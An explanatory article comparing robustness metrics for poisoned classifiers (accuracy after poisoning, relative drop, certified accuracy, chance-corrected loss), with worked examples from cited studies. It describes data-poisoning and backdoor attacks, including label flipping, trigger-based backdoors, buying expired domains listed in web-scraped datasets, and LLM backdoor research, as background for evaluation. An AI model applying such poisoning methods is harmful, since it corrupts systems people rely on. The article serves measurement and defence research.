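# Relative Drop and Absolute Accuracy as Robustness Measures for Poisoned Models

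## How a poisoned model is tested

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as e-mails or photographs into classes, learns from labelled examples, so anyone who can add or alter examples has some influence over how it sorts. Researchers mostly measure the harm by accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the model classifies correctly. They may report the model's accuracy after the attack, or the share of its original accuracy that it lost. These two figures can rank the same models in opposite orders, so a claim that one model withstands poisoning better than another may depend on which figure the researchers chose.

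Attackers often don't need access to a model to poison it. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, reports that Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and that spammers tried to corrupt Gmail's filter at about the same time by sending millions of e-mails. *SAGE* (2026) cites Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large web-scraped dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset still listed. Data poisoning also interests amateurs. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group on the subject, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

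### What attackers aim at

Some attackers manipulate part of the training data to make the model err as often as possible on ordinary test inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, calls this indiscriminate poisoning. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because a model that errs often enough becomes useless. The simplest example is random label flipping. The attacker picks training examples at random and gives each a wrong label, such as 2 for a handwritten 7, without changing the images.

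Other attackers want a wrong answer only on inputs they choose. A targeted attack aims at particular test inputs, while a backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. Overall accuracy then hardly changes, which makes the attack harder to notice, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out. Label flipping can also be targeted. In an experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the training set, left test accuracy unchanged at 87.6%, but the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, given a test set with the same mix. Accuracy suits attacks meant to lower it, but targeted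 and backdoor attacks need a separate measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

### The test step by step

The usual test trains the same kind of model twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a small version of this test in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained several classifiers on the clean training images, including a logistic regression (a simple linear model), which classified 90.05% of the test images correctly. They then picked 5% of the training images at random (400 images) and replaced each label with a randomly chosen wrong one. A new logistic regression trained on this set classified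 87.65% of the same, unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.90% with 10% of the training labels flipped and 83.00% with 20% flipped.

The test set has to stay clean because it is used to measure how well the poisoned model handles real inputs. If a fifth of the test labels were also wrong, a perfect classifier would score 80%, and the experimenter would mistake labeling errors for model errors.

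The poisoned model must be trained in the same way as the clean model it is compared with. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, train one classifier on clean data, then train another from scratch, with exactly the same settings, on the clean data plus the poison. They measure the attack by the difference between the two accuracies. If they had cut the second training short, the model would probably have underfitted, and the difference would have included accuracy lost to the shorter training.

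The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, though papers count it in slightly different ways. Lu and colleagues divide the number of added examples by the size of the original clean set. The choice of denominator hardly matters at a rate of 3%, which gives the attacker 2.9% of the enlarged set, but it matters at 40%, which gives the attacker under 29%. The strength of an attack also depends on the size of the training set and the type of attack. With the rate held at 3%, Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks did less damage as the training set grew. At the same rate, label flipping lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, by 0.16 points on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, while the attack that Lu and colleagues had designed lowered it by 5.54 points. Random label flipping is therefore a fairly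 mild test of a model. To compare two models fairly, an experimenter needs to use the same attack, rate and training set for both.

Experimenters repeat the procedure at several poisoning rates because the damage may not grow evenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that separates attacks on a computer network from harmless traffic. With 5% or 10% of the attack labels in its training data flipped, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set, and its accuracy was indistinguishable from the unpoisoned baseline. Its behaviour changed abruptly at the third and highest rate, so an experimenter who stopped at 10% would have wrongly concluded that it was immune.

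Accuracy does not always keep falling as more labels are flipped. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, Khan and Abusaqer saw the accuracy of a linear support vector machine (another simple classifier) drop from 76.65% to 70.05% with 10% of labels flipped, then rise slightly to 70.65% with 20% flipped. That rise amounts to 12 images out of 2,000 and may well be due to chance.

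A poisoned model is one whose training data somebody has corrupted. In an evasion attack, the training data are sound, and the attacker instead alters the inputs to a finished model, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to see. Both kinds of test yield a higher and a lower accuracy, but an evasion test runs one model on ordinary and manipulated inputs, while a poisoning test runs two models on the same inputs. Backdoor attacks involve both kinds of tampering, because the attacker must corrupt the training data and later put the trigger into the input. Some robustness scores that a reader might want to apply to poisoned models come from evasion research and are based on the assumption that both accuracies belong to a single trained model. In a poisoning test, the accuracies belong to two models, so they also reflect random variation between training runs.

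### The numbers and their units

Let C, the clean accuracy, stand for the accuracy on untampered test data of a model trained on untampered data. The unpoisoned model that supplies C is the reference model, and the choice of it is not always obvious. Let P, the accuracy after poisoning, stand for the accuracy on the same test data of the same kind of model trained on poisoned data. The point drop is C − P, in percentage points. The relative drop R is the share of clean accuracy that was lost:

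$$R = \frac{C - P}{C}$$

Take three invented models, X, Y and Z, which have all faced the same attack at the same poisoning rate.

| Model | C | P | Point drop | Relative drop R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 19/95 = 20% |
| Y | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 8/80 = 10% |
| Z | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 5/85 ≈ 5.9% |

Both drops can be negative. When Lu and colleagues used one of the older attacks against a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, its accuracy on MNIST rose from 99.13% to 99.55%, a point drop of −0.42.

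Neither drop accounts for the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With balanced classes, it is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. A model that scores 50% after poisoning is therefore no better than guessing if there are two classes, but five times as accurate as guessing if there are ten.

"Accuracy fell by 10%" can mean a fall of 10% of the starting accuracy or a fall of 10 percentage points. Y started at 80%, so it ends at 72% on the first reading, as in the table, and at 70% on the second. For a stated fall of d per cent, the two readings differ by d × (1 − C) points, where C is the clean accuracy as a fraction. The confusion therefore matters little for a model that starts close to 100%, but it matters more as C gets lower. For a stated fall of 10%, the readings differ by half a point at a clean accuracy of 95% and by five points at 50%.

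Published work too often leaves readers to work out whether a drop in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning (training spread over many participants' machines), cites "a 25% drop in global accuracy" from one experiment without saying which it means, although elsewhere it gives a drop explicitly in percentage points. If accuracy started at 80%, a relative drop of 25% would leave 60%, while a drop of 25 points would leave 55%. Lu and colleagues use the column heading "accuracy drop (%)" for drops in percentage points. Their convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.44% to 65.15%, which they list as a drop of 4.29, but the relative drop is 6.2%. Their tables show both accuracies beside the drop, so readers can tell what it means, but someone who saw only the 4.29 in another summary could easily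 mistake it for a relative drop.

Some authors measure how many times the error rate multiplies instead. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that one optimised label-flipping attack multiplied the classification error on MNIST by 6.0. X does very badly by this measure. Based on the accuracies in the table, its error rate rises from 5% to 24%, a factor of 4.8, while Y's rises from 20% to 28%, a factor of 1.4.

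### Two meanings of "clean accuracy"

In papers on backdoors, however, "clean accuracy" usually means the poisoned model's accuracy on clean test data, which is P in the notation above. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, under the abbreviation CACC, and cites several papers that do the same. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the same definition. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, likewise applies the term to the attacked model's behaviour on unaltered samples.

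In backdoor research, "clean" describes the test inputs, not the training data. This usage makes sense there because researchers mainly compare ordinary inputs with inputs containing the trigger, and they want to know whether the attacked model still looks normal on the ordinary ones. But it can lead to a serious mistake. By this convention X has a clean accuracy of 76%, and a reader who mistook that figure for C would think X was a mediocre model that had not yet been attacked.

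Context usually shows whether "clean accuracy" means C or P. Khan and Abusaqer write that under their backdoor attack "changes in clean accuracy" on MNIST stayed within 0.0115, or 1.15 points, across all models and poisoning rates. This accuracy must be P because it changes with the poisoning rate, while C is measured on a model trained without poison. The "Clean" column in the tables of Lu and colleagues gives C, with one figure per model regardless of how many attacks are listed in the row.

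### Why one number is not enough

A model's accuracy before an attack is a poor predictor of how much it will lose. When 20% of the MNIST labels were flipped, Khan and Abusaqer's random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, lost 0.75 points from a clean accuracy of 94.75%. Logistic regression started lower, at 90.05%, and lost the most, 7.05 points. The support vector machine started lowest, at 84.00%, and lost 4.95 points. C and P can vary independently, and any single score computed from them gives the same value to some models with quite different clean accuracies and losses.

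P alone cannot distinguish a good model damaged by an attack from a weaker model trained on clean data. The poisoned logistic regression scored 83.00%, one point below the support vector machine's score before poisoning. R doesn't show how accurate a model remains after the attack. With 10% of labels flipped, logistic regression and the support vector machine lost similar shares of their clean accuracy (4.6% and 4.2%), but logistic regression still classified 85.90% of the test images correctly, compared with 80.45% for the support vector machine.

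Evaluations therefore tend to print two numbers. Khan and Abusaqer set accuracy and point drop side by side, and so do Lu and colleagues. P and R together serve just as well, because the clean accuracy follows from them:

$$C = \frac{P}{1 - R}$$

For X this gives 76/0.8 = 95%, and for Y 72/0.9 = 80%. The formula fails only when R is 100%, because P is then zero and C could be any value. The point drop and the relative drop are a less useful pair to report. Dividing the first by the second also gives C (19/0.2 = 95 for X), but if the attack had no effect, both drops are zero and the reader can't tell how accurate the model was.

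## Accuracy after poisoning

The accuracy after poisoning, P, shows how many mistakes a user of the compromised model should expect. If the real inputs resemble the test set and the real attack resembles the simulated one, X will get 240 of every thousand inputs wrong, Y 280 and Z 200. Z is therefore the best choice for someone who must pick one of the three and is sure the attack will happen, regardless of X's 95% accuracy beforehand.

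The comparison is fair because all three models do the same task on the same test set, so a percentage point is the same number of correct answers for each. Different settings of a defence can be compared in the same way. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) attacked federated learning with fake participants that sent the central server tampered updates to the shared model instead of tampered data. One defence is to cap the size of each update. On Fashion-MNIST, the shared model reached 85% accuracy with no attack and no cap. Its highest accuracy under attack was 68%, with the cap at about 100. A tighter cap reduced the drop from unattacked to attacked accuracy, but it also shrank the honest updates, and accuracy under attack fell below 68%. Tuning the cap to minimise the drop would therefore have led to more errors.

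When researchers compare several attacks on one model, C is constant, so ranking the attacks by P gives the same order as ranking them by either drop. Cao and Gong therefore use test accuracy as their only metric.

P is also easier to measure than R because it doesn't require a clean model. A company that distrusts its training data can check a few thousand examples by hand, run the finished model on them and count the errors. To calculate R, it would also have to train a second model on clean data, and if it had enough clean data for that, it would probably use the second model instead.

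### When poisoning is only a possibility

P describes a model that somebody has definitely poisoned, but most people choosing a model face only a risk of that. Let q be the probability that an attacker poisons the training data in the way the test simulated. The model then has accuracy P with probability q and accuracy C otherwise, so its expected accuracy is

$$E = (1 - q)\,C + q\,P = C - q\,(C - P)$$

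Since C − P equals C × R, this is the same as

$$E = C\,(1 - qR)$$

The formula gives 95 − 19q for X and 85 − 5q for Z. The two are equal when 14q = 10, so the break-even probability is 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that, X is the better choice. With a 10% risk of poisoning, X has an expected accuracy of 93.1% and Z has 84.5%. At 50%, X still leads by 85.5% to 82.5%, but at 90%, Z leads by 80.5% to 77.9%.

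For any two models where one leads before poisoning and the other leads afterwards, the break-even point is

$$q^* = \frac{\text{lead before}}{\text{lead before} + \text{lead after}}$$

X is 10 points more accurate than Z before the attack and 4 points less accurate after it, so their break-even point is 10/14. X and Y have no break-even point because X is more accurate both before and after the attack.

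Ranking models by P therefore amounts to setting q to 1, and ranking them by C amounts to setting it to 0. Neither is usually realistic, but q is hard to estimate and may differ between models. For example, X might have learned from web pages that anyone can edit, while Z learned from records kept on site. If Z has no risk of being poisoned, its accuracy is 85%, and X has a lower expected accuracy than Z once the risk to X exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53.

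Expected accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't suit users who need accuracy to stay above a fixed minimum. If a task becomes dangerous below 78%, X is unsuitable however unlikely the attack is, because an attack would reduce its accuracy to 76%. P is the right figure for these users.

### Certified accuracy

A measured P applies only to the attack the experimenters tried. A cleverer attack with the same budget might do far more harm, as Lu and colleagues' attack did compared with random label flipping. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how well the model would do against the worst possible attack. Certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model provably still classifies correctly under any attack of a stated size, is a lower limit. For label flipping, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar,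 Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines it at r flips as the fraction of test samples whose prediction is correct and cannot be changed by any set of up to r flips.

A simple voting scheme can give a proof of this kind without trying every possible set of flips, which nobody could do. The defender splits the training set into, say, 1,000 separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every test image. The defender must assign images to parts without looking at their labels, so that an attacker can't move images between parts by relabelling them. Each flipped label then affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

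Suppose 700 classifiers vote "cat", 200 vote "dog" and the rest are scattered over other classes. A vote that moves from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two. After 249 flips, "cat" still leads 451 to 449 at worst, so the defender can certify this image against 249 flips. If "cat" is also the right answer, the image counts towards certified accuracy at every budget up to 249.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result that used this method on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 parts, certified accuracy was 50% against 392 flipped labels, about 0.8% of the 50,000 training images.

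The guarantee is often pessimistic. The voting proof assumes that a single flip can change a classifier's vote, when it may take many more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid that assumption by calculating how many flips a very wide neural network can withstand. They certified some CIFAR-10 test images at up to 1,000 flips, while the 2021 method certified none beyond 500. Even an exact calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because it allows the attacker a different set of flips for each test image, whereas a real attacker must use one set for all of them.

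Certificates also exist for attacks that alter the training images themselves. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, considered an attacker who slightly changes some training images and later adds an equally slight trigger to the test image. They trained 10,000 classifiers on random samples of the training data, with random noise added, and combined their outputs. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified over 45% of the test images with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method could certify practically no test images when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

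That is a clear improvement on the earlier method, but 45% is low for a task with two classes. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, however much the training data was poisoned.

The same program shows why researchers report certified accuracy as an absolute figure. Its accuracy doesn't fall under attack, so its relative drop is zero at every poisoning rate, and only the absolute figure reveals that it is useless. Real certified models have a milder version of this problem, because classifiers that each see a small part of the data don't learn much. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven classes, Gosch and colleagues report that a single classifier reached about 79% accuracy, but when they divided the labels among 80 classifiers, the vote was only about 40% accurate before any attack. With 281 classifiers, each had about four labelled papers to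 learn from, fewer than the number of classes. Dividing a certified figure by the ensemble's own clean accuracy would hide this loss of accuracy.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand, a figure that leaves out the initial errors. They also report certified accuracy, which readers need because an ensemble could do well on the first figure while getting most images wrong.

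### Reading tables of P

Papers on defences often present their main results as a grid of values of P, as *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) does. A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other, using each item's neighbours, so wrong labels can do damage well beyond the items that carry them. The paper's defence, CoLAT, repeatedly picks out training items whose labels clash with their neighbours' and gives them the labels that are hardest for the network to fit, so that the network learns not to depend too heavily on any one label.

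The paper compares CoLAT with four other defences and an undefended network. Each figure below is an average of five runs on Cora ML under SMulti, an attack that flips labels so as to do as much harm as possible.

| Training method | No poisoning (C) | P, 10% poisoned | P, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.70% | 66.73% | 35.61% |
| PIGNN | 82.36% | 74.53% | 48.91% |
| RTGNN | 62.97% | 57.39% | 43.64% |
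| CRGNN | 80.88% | 62.11% | 34.15% |
| CP | 81.22% | 69.72% | 37.60% |
| CoLAT | 83.77% | 78.79% | 67.39% |

The "Clean" row in the original table can mislead because it shows the undefended network, and most of its numbers are for poisoned models. C is in the "Clean Dataset" column. Red type marks the highest accuracy in each column.

Such a table is best read down a column, because every entry there has the same dataset, attack and poisoning rate. At 30% poisoning, CoLAT beats the next best method by 18.5 points, a large and useful difference that amounts to 185 fewer errors per thousand papers. The red type does not show the size of a lead, however. On another dataset, Citeseer, with 10% poisoning by the same attack, CoLAT's accuracy is 71.42% and PIGNN's is 71.26%, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

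The best and worst methods can change from one column to the next. RTGNN comes last at 10% and third at 30%. Compared with no defence, it is almost 20 points less accurate when nobody attacks and 8 points more accurate when an attacker poisons 30% of the labels. By the formula above, it is worth using only if the probability of such an attack exceeds 0.71, which is almost the same threshold as for Z against X.

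CoLAT has no such trade-off on Cora ML, where it is the most accurate method with or without poisoning. On Actor, a harder dataset, it scores 27.77% on clean labels against 29.42% for the undefended network, and 24.35% against 19.97% when SMulti poisons 10% of the labels. The break-even probability of poisoning on Actor is about 0.27. Both here and in the earlier trade-off, the poisoned columns alone don't show how much accuracy the defence loses on clean labels.

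### What P hides

A model that scores 80% after poisoning may have scored 81% or 95% before it. Accuracy after poisoning, P, is the same in both cases, even though the attack reduced the number of correct answers by 10 per thousand in the first and 150 per thousand in the second.

A column of P values can therefore look like a test of robustness even when the attack barely worked, and only the clean column beside it shows whether it did. On Coauthor-Physics, a network of physicists linked by joint papers, the undefended model in the study by Bissessur and colleagues scored 91.63% on clean labels and 91.61% after the NTK attack poisoned 5% of the labels. CoLAT has the highest P value at that rate, 92.48%, but there was hardly any damage for a defence to prevent, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each method classifies physicists. When the same attack poisoned 10% of the labels, the undefended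 model fell to 65.79%, and the P values began to measure resistance to poisoning.

P also depends on both the harm done by an attack and the difficulty of the task, so scores from different datasets can't be compared. With 5% NTK poisoning, the undefended network's accuracy on Actor fell from 29.42% to 28.49%. With 30% SMulti poisoning, its accuracy on Cora ML fell from 82.70% to 35.61%. P is higher on Cora ML, even though the network lost more than half of its accuracy there and less than a point on Actor. Actor is a hard dataset for these networks because its links join actors who appear together, which is a poor guide to their class.

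Like the two drops, P does not account for the chance level. On Actor, which has five classes, the undefended network scored 10.79%, worse than guessing, when SMulti poisoned 30% of the labels. The same accuracy would be more than ten times the chance level on Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes that Cao and Gong used.

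## Relative drop from clean accuracy

The relative drop R compares each model with its own clean accuracy, so it separates an attack's harm from the task's difficulty better than P does. For the undefended network, R is 56.9% on heavily poisoned Cora ML and 3.2% on lightly poisoned Actor, even though P is lower on Actor.

R measures the net loss of correct answers, so it can be lower than the chance that the attack spoils a correct answer. On 1,000 test inputs, the attack cuts X's correct answers from 950 to 760, a relative drop of 20%. If 30 of those 760 are inputs that X used to get wrong, the attack has spoiled 220 answers, or 23% of the 950.

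### One ratio under several names

Researchers have introduced this ratio several times, mostly outside poisoning research. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, call it Relative Loss of Accuracy and trace it to their 2011 comparison of classifiers. They study noisy labels, which are training labels that are wrong by accident, for example because of data-entry errors. They simulate this noise by flipping labels at random, so their measure and their criticisms of it apply directly to poisoning.

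Other versions come from tests that give a finished model altered inputs. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on instructions altered with typos, synonyms or irrelevant sentences. Its Performance Drop Rate is one minus the ratio of the new score to the original score, which is the same as R. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) tested video classifiers on blurred, shaky and compressed clips. It reports "relative robustness", which is 1 − R, the share of accuracy that remains. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, June 2026) uses the same name and formula for object detectors.

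X has a Relative Loss of Accuracy and a Performance Drop Rate of 0.20, and a relative robustness of 0.80. Higher values are worse for the first two and better for the third. Schiappa and colleagues also report "absolute robustness", which is one minus the point drop as a fraction. Its name makes it easy to confuse with P, but X's absolute robustness is 0.81 and its P is 76%.

### Why divide by clean accuracy

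The usual argument for dividing the drop by clean accuracy is that it makes results from different tasks comparable. Zhu and colleagues tested language models on 13 datasets, covering tasks from grammar to translation and mathematics. They scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by word overlap with the right answer, and translation by similarity to a reference translation. They argue that the absolute drop may not give a meaningful comparison across such different scales and starting points. For example, if a translation score falls from 30 to 15 and an accuracy falls from 90 to 75, both lose 15 points, but the translation score falls by half and the accuracy by a sixth.

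Schiappa and colleagues make a similar argument about models that do the same task. The models start from different accuracies on the same videos, so the size of each drop depends partly on how much accuracy the model had to lose. Sáez and colleagues add that the ratio is easy to interpret and that, when two models lose the same number of points, it favours the one with the higher clean accuracy. For example, a 10-point loss is a relative drop of 10.5% from a clean accuracy of 95%, but 20% from a clean accuracy of 50%.

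The ratio can also help explain a good result. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested detectors on images with added snow, fog, noise and blur. A detector may do well on such images because it is better in general or because the corruption affects it less, and the share of its clean score that it keeps helps distinguish the two. Michaelis and colleagues rank the detectors by absolute score on corrupted images and report the ratio alongside it.

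Dividing by the clean score doesn't make datasets fully comparable. In *Robust Onion*, detectors kept about 60% of their clean score on pixelated images from ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to the images. About half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% of the COCO images, and large, isolated objects are easier to find in a coarse picture. The ratio adjusts for a detector's starting score but not for how easily noise spoils a particular set of images. The same problem would arise when comparing R across two training sets if one were easier to poison.

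### Is the ratio independent of accuracy?

*Robust Onion* goes further and states that relative robustness is "independent of absolute performance". But a plot in the same paper shows the two rising together roughly linearly, and Pathak and colleagues use this relationship to explain other researchers' findings. The table shows some of their COCO results as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right.

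| Detector | Clean score | Pixelated score | Point drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-Worldv2-S | 37.5 | 5.3 | 32.2 | 14% |
| YOLO-Worldv2-X | 46.7 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 21% |
| GLIP-T (A) | 42.9 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 47% |
| GLIP-T (B) | 44.9 | 22.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| GLIP-T (C) | 46.7 | 25.7 | 21.0 | 55% |
| GLIP-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 17.0 | 67% |
| FIBER-B, tuned on RefCOCO | 15.5 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 70% |

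The claim is true in that the clean score doesn't determine the ratio. YOLO-Worldv2-X and GLIP-T (C) both start at 46.7, but the first keeps 21% and the second 55%. The claim is false statistically, because the GLIP models' clean scores alone are enough to rank their ratios correctly.

Better detectors may withstand noise better, perhaps because something else, such as model size, improves both, so this correlation doesn't mean that the ratio is faulty. Larger detectors in the study tended to keep a larger share of their score. The correlation also doesn't prove that raising a detector's clean score would make it more robust. FIBER-B, after further training on a different task, has by far the lowest clean score in the table but the highest ratio.

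Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because the same loss in points is a smaller share of a higher score. Michaelis and colleagues compared four versions of one detector, Faster R-CNN, that differed in their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Their clean scores ranged from 36.3 to 41.3, and each lost about 18 points on corrupted images. The share of the clean score that they kept therefore rose from 50.2% for the weakest to 56.6% for the strongest. YOLO-Worldv2-X lost about 5 points more than the small version but still kept a larger share of its clean score. Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since GLIP-L also lost fewer points than the smaller GLIP models.

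Dividing by C removes the influence of clean accuracy only if the damage is proportional to it. Michaelis and colleagues found roughly this pattern among detectors that shared a backbone but differed in their later stages, all of which kept about 50% of their clean performance. If every model instead loses the same number of points, R favours those with higher clean accuracy, while the point drop is the same for all. A researcher usually can't know in advance which pattern an attack will follow. To claim that one model resists poisoning better than another regardless of accuracy, it is safer to compare models with similar C than to rely on the division.

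### What a low relative drop can hide

A classifier that guesses at random has a relative drop of zero, like the program that always answers "1". Sáez and colleagues object that, by this measure, a good classifier that loses even a little accuracy is less robust than one that guesses, although it remains far more useful.

Some models in real benchmarks do little better than guessing. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One version of the ALBEF model sorted satellite images into ten classes with 17.4% accuracy at full resolution and 17.3% after shrinking. It kept 99.1% of its full-resolution accuracy, but that accuracy was only 7.4 points above chance.

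A related objection is that weak models have little accuracy to lose. Sáez and colleagues argue that a classifier that learns little from clean data often produces a model too general for noise to affect much. A low R then reflects the failure to learn, not an ability to cope with wrong labels. The tuned FIBER-B detector in the table may be an example, since it started with a very low score and kept 70% of it after losing 4.6 points. The supplement to *Robust Onion* itself calls the robustness scores of such models abnormally high.

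*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for questions about public figures, books and countries, which were reworded and given typos without changing their meaning. Flan-T5-XXL, the least accurate of the seven models on these questions, answered 13% correctly both before and after the changes. Mixtral, the most accurate, fell from 39% to 36%. Flan-T5-XXL has the better R, but it gets about 230 more of every thousand changed questions wrong than Mixtral does.

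Negative values of R are also a problem because they look like exceptional robustness. In an invented example from Sáez and colleagues, adding noise raises one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 84% and another's from 30% to 34%. Their relative drops are −5% and −13%, so the second classifier appears more robust even though it still gets two thirds of its answers wrong. Sáez and colleagues found real cases of this kind in an experiment on 32 datasets.

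The reply to these objections is that R is meant to measure sensitivity, not quality. Ackerman and colleagues say that a model can be robust and still perform badly. By that definition, zero is the correct score for a guesser, since wrong training labels don't change its accuracy. Sáez and colleagues use a stricter definition from earlier work in statistics, which requires a robust method to perform well without noise too. The disagreement is partly about what "robust" means, and reporting C or P alongside R resolves most of it.

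The reply is less convincing when the model is weak but still better than chance. A model two points above chance can lose only two points before it reaches chance, so we can learn little about its sensitivity or its quality from a small R. Zhu and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by first testing their models on unaltered instructions and excluding those that did badly. Researchers studying poisoning could do the same by setting a minimum clean accuracy before they compare relative drops.

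Even as a measure of sensitivity, R can miss changes that cancel out. If a two-class model guesses at random each time it sees an image, about half of its correct answers become wrong and half of its wrong answers become correct, so R stays near zero. Counting only the inputs that the model originally got right would show a 50% loss. *LR0.FM* considers this approach but rejects it because tracking every prediction could be impractical on datasets with millions of images. Tracking every prediction would be easy in a poisoning test on a few thousand images, but a model that always gave the same answer would still appear perfectly stable.

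### Gains count for more than losses

R can't exceed 100%, because accuracy can't fall below zero, but R has no lower limit. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with two opposite changes. A score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a relative drop of 87.5%, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a relative drop of −700%. Averaging the two gives about −306%, which suggests a large improvement even though the gain and the loss were both 0.7.

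Such values occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues took instructions altered to mislead one language model and gave them to another. For one type of alteration, transferred from Flan-T5 to Vicuna, the average drop was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points. Since no single drop can exceed 100%, a spread this wide means that Vicuna's score rose to about eight times its original level in at least one case, so the average is a poor measure of the typical result.

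The ratio is also undefined when the original score is zero and the new score is higher. This matters if researchers calculate it separately for each question and mark each answer right or wrong. Ackerman and colleagues point out that researchers leave a question out of the average when a model gets the original wrong but some rewordings right. When the original answer was right, the score can only stay the same or fall, so the average includes losses but not the wrong answers that rewording corrects.

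As a symmetric alternative, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. In the notation used here, with C and P as fractions, it is

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{P} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{C}$$

Cohen's h, divided by π, runs from −1 to 1. A change in score from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5, and the reverse gives 0.5. Cohen's h is defined even when the original score is zero, but a model that guesses at random still gets a zero, which counts as perfect robustness.

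The asymmetry is a minor problem in most poisoning tests, because experimenters usually calculate R from accuracy on a whole test set, where C is well above zero, and poisoning rarely improves a good model by much. A rise from 80% to 82% gives a relative drop of −2.5%, about the same size as the 2.4% drop given by a fall from 82% to 80%. The asymmetry becomes serious when C is low, as it can be on tasks with many classes.

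### Allowing for guessing

A useful model has lost everything that made it useful by the time it is no better than guessing, but its R is then well below 100%. Let c be the chance level. Putting P = c into the formula for R gives the largest relative drop that is possible before the model is guessing:

$$R_{\text{max}} = \frac{C - c}{C} = 1 - \frac{c}{C}$$

With two balanced classes, an attack that reduces a model to chance accuracy gives a relative drop R of 47% if the model's clean accuracy is 95%, and 17% if it is 60%. With 100 classes, R is 99% at a clean accuracy of 95%. An attack can push R above these values only by making the model less accurate than random guessing.

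The limit weakens the argument that R makes tasks comparable. Two models that start at 95% accuracy and have an R of 45% both end at about 52%. That is barely better than chance on a task with two classes, but more than fifty times chance on a task with 100.

A simple correction is to divide the point drop by the model's lead over guessing instead of by its whole accuracy:

$$\text{chance-corrected loss} = \frac{C - P}{C - c}$$

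Dividing the relative drop R by the largest R possible before a model is reduced to guessing gives the share of its lead over guessing that the model lost. With two classes, guessing is 50% accurate. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 70% accuracy and another from 60% to 55%. The second looks much more robust by relative drop, at 8% against 22%, but both models lost half of their lead over guessing. The first model's lead shrank from 40 points to 20, and the second's from 10 to 5. If the second had fallen to 54%, its R would still be only 10%, but it would have lost 60% of its lead, more than the first.

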